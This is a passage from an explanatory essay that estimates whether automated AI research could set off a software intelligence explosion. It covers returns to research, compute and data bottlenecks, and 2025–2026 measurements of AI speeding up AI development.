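Now suppose that AI does all of it. AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so with a fixed stock of chips, *I* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)*

The ratio r is λ divided by β. If r is greater than one, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If r equals one, growth is exponential. If r is less than one, progress slows down but never stops.

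This threshold assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of useful AI labour. If each doubling of efficiency added only half a doubling of labour, the threshold for r would be two.

Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much research as the one before, because researchers have to match everything done so far. But each doubling also multiplies efficiency, and with it the AI workforce, by 2^r. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 2 ÷ 2^r years, and each later doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the one before it.

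| r | Each doubling of research takes | Time for ten doublings | Gain in efficiency by then | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years | about a million-fold | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 5.8 years | about 4,100-fold | 7.7 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | about 1,000-fold | no limit |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 256-fold | no limit |

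The last column comes from adding up the doublings in years:

*r = 2: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2*

*r = 1.2: 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 7.7*

*r = 0.8: 1 + 1.15 + 1.32 + 1.52 + … grows without limit*

If r is above one, the terms shrink by a constant proportion, so the sum converges and efficiency would reach infinity at a finite date. If r is one or less, the terms never shrink and the sum grows without limit.

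An r just above the threshold of one doesn't make progress dramatic. When r is 1.2, the first four doublings take about 3.3 years, compared with 4 years when r is exactly one, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and AI systems take a month to double the quality of their software. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in just under a year before progress slows greatly.

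(Eth and Davidson count doublings of software instead of doublings of research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so if each takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7.)

### Computer chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, found their best data in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers track the strength of each version, and they know how much a faster computer raises a program's rating. Erdil and colleagues could therefore convert gains in strength into equivalent reductions in computing, with about 99 rating points for each doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes.

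From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 when they fitted a version of Jones's equation to the full record. Division is reliable when research and efficiency both grow steadily, but testing, the measure of research here, did not. If the number of tests per day had stayed constant, the developers would still have found improvements, and dividing by zero growth would have made r infinite.

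The estimate of 0.83 is below the threshold of one, but its standard error of 0.15 is too large to rule out a value of one. The tests also use mostly computer time, so the estimate may measure the value of running experiments more than the value of having more or better researchers.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of improvement over several years. They measured the amount of research by the number of people publishing papers on each subject.

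| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (a kind of planning problem) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

A single rate of improvement can't determine all the unknowns in the equation, so the researchers began with a very broad guess about r and used the data to narrow it. The satisfiability figure is especially rough because its two-year doubling time comes from combining Moore's law, with its usual two-year doubling, with a finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. All four central estimates of r are above one, but only the satisfiability estimate has its whole range above one, and current AI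 systems don't depend much on satisfiability programs.

### Language models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI extended this work to language models, measuring research by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both with wide ranges. Language models are the most relevant case because AI companies now use them to do research.

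But the estimate for language models depends heavily on the measure of research. Ho and Whitfill also tried combining OpenAI's staff numbers and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025, weighted by their shares of the research budget. This combined measure grew slightly faster than the efficiency of training language models, which gives an r of about 0.96. That is half the previous estimate, and just below the threshold instead of well above it.

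### Adjusting the estimates

Eth and Davidson wanted an estimate for all AI software, including improvements that measures of training efficiency miss. They relied mainly on Epoch AI's results and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Across many families of algorithms, the median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7 per cent a year, so r would be about 4.

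They then argued that the true r for AI could be higher. Combining better training methods with improvements made after training, such as better prompts, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, might double it again. Their best guess was an r between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers could run more experiments every year and look for methods that work only on larger computers.

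Davidson and Tom Houlden set out a longer series of adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They count software as doubling when an improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies of an AI. This includes gains in speed and capability as well as efficiency, so their r isn't quite the same quantity as Epoch AI's.

| Step | Reason | r |
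|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Researchers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can't move on to larger computers | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

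Most of these steps involve some guesswork. For the doubling in the second row, small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The 9/16 comes from two studies of image recognition. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the gap as the effect of growing hardware, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

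The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the starting point only because large increases and large reductions nearly cancel. If the factor in the second row were 1.7 instead of 2, r would be about 1.0, and without that step it would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden reflect this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

### Why the estimates differ

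Much of the disagreement is about whose research to count. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months. If only specialists in the field are counted, and their number doubles every year, r is about 1.3. If all computer scientists are counted, and their number doubles every three years, r is 4. A new field's own workforce usually grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing, which makes r look low. But specialists also use ideas from other fields. For example, current language models connect their layers using a method from computer vision, and a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it.

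Some of the growth in research may be a result of progress rather than a cause of it, because money and people tend to go to fields that already look promising. Erdil and colleagues point out that this could make r look too high or too low, and they found no good way to correct for it.

Another problem is that the efficiency figures may not measure what Jones's equation describes, which is a series of ideas that researchers discover. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better training data. Much of the measured gain might also come from a few methods that save more compute as companies train larger models. If so, some of the apparent return to research came from having more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it.

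Applying Jones's equation to an intelligence explosion also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Jones was describing economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour hundreds of times very quickly. Under the equation, as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers working at the same time could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others. How far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute is a separate dispute.

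These estimates alone therefore do not justify a confident forecast in either direction. Most of the ranges include an r of 1, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still arrives at a central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency. The estimates do count against the view that diminishing returns obviously rule out an explosion. If r for AI software were as low as the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues' data suggest for the whole economy, the feedback would fade quickly, but most estimates for software are several times higher.

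### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden used their range for r to forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe or legal.

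In Davidson and Houlden's model, faster thinking speeds up software progress more than extra researchers do. With their median assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Both changes together make it about 15 times as fast. Faster thinking helps more because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which a single faster researcher doesn't do. The separate speedups are far below 30 because compute for experiments doesn't grow. Davidson and Houlden assumed the advantage of faster thinking rather than measuring it.

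They also looked at surveys of AI researchers, including one in which five people estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. For software progress, they chose a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. These figures were cautious partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

Progress then continues until software approaches a ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would therefore gain about four factors of ten, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. They add another four to ten because AI could have better teaching material than people, study for longer than a human lifetime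 and use better learning methods. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

They measure progress in years at the recent rate, counting both software and compute. They assume that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. Getting from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took about three years. In a forecast published in August 2025, they estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would.

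The table gives the unrounded results of their simulations. The last column shows what would happen if the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, with the same range of 2 to 32 and every doubling in it equally likely.

| Amount of progress | Forecast | With a constant pace after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
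| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over one year, removing all feedback after the initial speed-up barely changes the forecast. The headline figure of 60 per cent therefore depends mostly on how much Davidson and Houlden expect research to speed up with 900 times as much labour. A single speed-up followed by steady progress doesn't count as an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, so the figure is not the probability of one. Feedback matters much more over four months, where it roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress and makes ten years of progress possible.

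The feedback is also weak in their median case. When r is 1.2 and they allow for duplicated work and limited compute, each doubling of software takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. At that rate, software would have to improve a million-fold before progress was twice as fast as at the start. But r falls as software approaches its ceiling, and drops below one about a sixth of the way there. In the median case, progress therefore jumps to about eight times its old speed, gets a little faster for a while and then slows down. The more dramatic results come from simulations in which r starts well above 1.2 or the initial speed-up is much larger than eightfold.

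## 2025 to 2026: whether limited chips and data would stop the process

Davidson and Houlden assumed that 900 times as much research labour would make software progress only about eight times as fast, partly because compute for experiments would not grow. The strongest technical objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a fixed stock of chips would limit progress far more than they assumed.

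### Why more thinking might not replace chips

To test a new training method, researchers train one model with it and one without it, compare the two, and often repeat the test with larger models. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but that gain ends once every experiment is well designed. If each new improvement also takes more experiments than the last, progress with a fixed number of chips eventually slows.

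Economists would ask whether labour and compute are *complements*, inputs that need each other, or *substitutes*, where plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They often answer with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

*Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

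- *Y* is the pace of software progress.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial.
- *ρ* (rho) is the substitution parameter. Below zero, labour and compute are complements. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

Let *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today, and suppose that labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the compute term:

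*Y = (½)^(1/ρ)*

*ρ = −0.2: 2^5 = 32*

*ρ = −0.5: 2^2 = 4*

So if ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. The table shows how quickly research approaches its limit.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times the pace | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
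| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had suggested a value of −0.4, which comes from a study of American factories and gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson says economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to 100.

A 32-fold ceiling on research speed would still allow a burst of progress. If unlimited AI labour arrives at once, the first doubling of efficiency would have taken a year at the old pace, and each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, then the first doubling takes 11 days and the seventh takes about four months. All seven fit into roughly a year and improve efficiency 128-fold, although progress slows from the start. With a fourfold ceiling, fewer than three doublings fit into the same period.

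The ceiling also depends heavily on the equal weights in the formula. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Ho and Whitfill use these and similar figures to estimate that compute should get about two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

Fixed compute makes an explosion harder even when ρ is zero and there is no ceiling. If labour and compute have equal weight, each doubling of labour adds only half a doubling of research, so progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above two. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the threshold rises to three. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r was 1.89.

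### Why the limit may be weaker than it looks

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The factory estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also tend to cover short periods, and estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms adapt how they work to the resources they have plenty of. Firms may need years to adapt, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

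The factory estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the distinction matters because a shortage of chips, like Kelly's slow laboratory experiments, limits the gains from faster thinking more than the gains from better judgement.

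Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at least tenfold by running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and optimising every piece of code. This intuition is reasonable, but nobody has observed such researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

His best argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so a fixed stock of chips need not cap progress. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes a related criticism of the CES formula, which describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion unfolds over time.

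This argument fails if the useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Better algorithms make such a run produce a more capable model, but they don't increase the number of runs the chips can carry out. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for experiments of this size fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that small experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is small for a leading company, but uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago.

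Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the shortage of chips would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. The table partly supports this, since its results for those two values differ by a factor of three with 900 times the labour and by a factor of more than forty with a million times. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI companies could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year without more hardware.

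### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from AI companies instead of the factory data to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Research labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. If σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions.

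In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above one, an explosion depends only on the returns to research. If σ is below one, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But then a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, a company that minimises its costs will use six times as much compute per employee, so compute takes up a much larger share of its spending. If σ is zero, the company keeps the same amount of compute per employee and pays less for it.

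The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where available and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

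They had almost no data on research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Because the method relies on changes over time, an error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute in two ways. One measure counts calculations, and the other counts how many experiments as large as the company's main training runs the research compute could support.

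| Data used | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first column suggests that labour can replace compute, and the second that it hardly can at all. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

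The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies also devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If research progress depends on the number of calculations, companies bought much more of something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. If it depends on large experiments, they kept paying for something that was getting more expensive rather than relying more on staff, as they would if staff could not replace it.

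Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The second has a serious weakness because research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so the number of large experiments each company could run never changes. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change.

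They describe all their checks as giving similar results. That slightly overstates the agreement for the first version, because σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and values just below and just above one have opposite implications. They conclude that an explosion is plausible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and that scarce chips may prevent one if they can't. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

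### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are good enough only if the best ideas work at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying the separate savings would give.

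Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they varied the size of the models. Current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

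Gundlach and colleagues attribute another factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, a change that also mattered more in large models. If every doubling is counted equally, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold improvement they could reconstruct.

This would mean that efficiency can appear to improve without anybody inventing anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of model every year, using more compute each time. In one of their examples, the model's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, but its advantage over a basic transformer stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used for comparison.

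In a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stop growing, and so would these gains. AI researchers would have to rely entirely on new inventions to keep up the pace, and they might struggle to recognise the best ones. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits became clear only as models grew.

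Josephson's team also combined three improvements that work at any scale and found a 3.5-fold gain on a small model, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more for the transformer at large scale. This fits the version of Whitfill and Wu's study in which large experiments are essential.

The figure of 88 per cent overstates how much progress came from growth in compute, because somebody had to invent the transformer, which was already far more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also extended the trend to 2023 training runs, which used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM experiments. LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, although the two main changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers varied the gap between the trends by 25 per cent. The study ends in 2023, before companies made large gains by training models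 to reason.

Companies with limited compute can still make progress. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best in large models.

Davidson later accepted that this could be a serious obstacle. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction of almost this size, but Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models does not. Halving the latter gives about 0.95, which is just below the threshold even before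 accounting for any shortage of compute for experiments.

### How much of the progress is better data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At that rate, software would have improved almost a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain a gain that large, and suspects that much apparent algorithmic progress is really better data.

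Beren Millidge had made the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Companies used to train models on web pages with little filtering. They now select and rewrite text and generate more of it with AI, often to teach particular skills. One early example of learning from another model's output is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. (This leaves out the compute that went into BERT itself, so such methods can make progress look faster than it is.)

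In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a publicly known training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total, well short of the factor of 44 expected if the two effects multiplied.

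The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost any text. They also argue that better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot measure.

If data explains most of the progress, chips may be less of an obstacle, because gains from better data may not require ever larger training runs. Ho suggests that an explosion might even come from building better practice tasks for AI systems. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI could speed up this work, since much of it involves training models on different data and seeing which performs best.

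But most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same stock of web pages, and the gains from choosing within a fixed stock are limited. Ho thinks scarce compute will probably prevent AI progress from "accelerating like crazy", though he gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of much the same outcome.

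### Whether data would run short

Many AI research skills exist only in people's heads. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI systems would need data about those skills before they could take over the research. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

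Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies. To build tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He warns that if companies try to expand this work too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

Davidson agrees that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, but he claims it would not stop an explosion once AI systems could do the research. He does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem, because software progress includes learning more from the same data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments.

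He is more concerned about data quality. Companies have improved their data by collecting what people already know, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist. They can do some of this by thinking longer about each problem and by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. But this will be slower and use scarce compute.

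New methods create a further difficulty, which Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. AI systems may be worse at research with the new method than they were with the old one until they generate enough examples or learn from fewer.

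Davidson argues that these handicaps would slow every step by about the same proportion and so would not prevent acceleration. For example, if each doubling took 50 per cent longer, doublings that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. If the pattern continued, an endless series of doublings would take 36 months in total instead of 24. He would be surprised if a lack of data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

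The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays constant. The handicap might grow as AI systems move further from anything people have written about. In the example, it would have to double at every step to cancel the acceleration. But in Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by just over 3 per cent per doubling would be enough. Nobody has measured whether the handicap would grow. Data shortages are therefore a serious objection only if the feedback is barely strong enough to cause an explosion.

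### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much progress comes from each.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and see how much they discover.
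- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Patel and Han have run the first kind of test, and Gundlach and colleagues the third, but only with small models. Ho and Whitfill recognise that a proper test at the largest scale would need as much compute as a leading company's main training run, which few organisations can afford.

No one appears to have published the second experiment with human researchers. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials in 2025, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they would like AI companies to provide. A month later, Tadepalli left a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

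The closest tests of whether limited chips hold back research use AI agents in place of people. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips. The papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 chip-hours each to train a model. Agents that used more chip-hours did not produce better-rated models, and one that used 19 beat two that used about 1,000. But the agents also differed in skill and chose how much compute to use, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of compute.

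*MLS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could divide a limited budget among experiments of different sizes. The agents generally did worse than when they could run only a fixed number of full-size tests.

These results show that poor judgement held the agents back more than a lack of chips did. An agent that wastes its experiments gains little from running more of them, so the results do not show that better researchers would have enough chips. Compute could become the main limit as judgement improves.

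A more informative test would vary the compute budget for agents of different abilities and measure whether the better agents gain more from extra compute. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, makes part of this possible by letting experimenters change an agent's budget while keeping everything else the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier approach, asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

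## 2025 to 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research

The agents in those tests worked alone, but inside AI companies, agents mostly work for human researchers. Since 2025, the companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure how much these agents speed up the research.

### Early evidence

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a program and a way to score it automatically. Google's language model, Gemini, proposes changes to the program. The system then runs and scores each altered version, and the best ones become starting points for further changes.

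AlphaEvolve also improved a program that helps train Gemini itself. It found a better way to split a large calculation into smaller pieces, which made the calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the gain was small. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Speeding up a known calculation is also unusually easy to score, because the new version only has to give the same answers sooner.

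Two months later, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. They had expected the tools to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved 20 per cent.

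These programmers knew their projects extremely well and were using the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about other people or later tools. It is more worrying that they misjudged how AI affected their speed, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. By then many programmers were leaving out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true gain was larger and began redesigning the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

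### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Its model, Claude, investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic then weighted the categories by staff time.

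The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, the AI does most of a task in response to a high-level request and people only supervise. In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 and none was at AL5. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the share done with only high-level supervision at 1 per cent in March 2026.

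A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is very fast, but the way the index works may explain part of it. A category counts in full once it reaches AL4 and not at all before, so a modest improvement in the model can bring many categories to AL4 at once. Claude also did the rating, and a separate copy of a model may share its mistakes.

Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent took no staff time and everything else took as long as before, staff would get through 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. If AI also halved the time that the rest took, they would get through 2.7 times as much, but the index would still be 26 per cent.

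### Code, surveys and agent hours

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

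Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert the figure into a gain in research output. The calculation, in a July note for METR (2026), supposes that engineers used to spend half their time writing code and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. With a standard economic formula in which code and other work partly make up for each other, the result is:

*gain in output = 8^½ ≈ 2.8*

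If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Others at METR disagreed with these assumptions. A reader objected that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but they still found good ones about as often as before.

The opposite assumption is that engineers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If so, even instant coding would free only the half of their time that coding used to take, so they could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise would be impossible unless the proportions can change or much of the new code is code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

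Some of the work AI does is work that no person would have been assigned. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Fewer errors are useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned a person to the job for four years, so the company did not gain four years of research.

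Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had stronger doubts about an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It thought the answers provided little evidence because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and because people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

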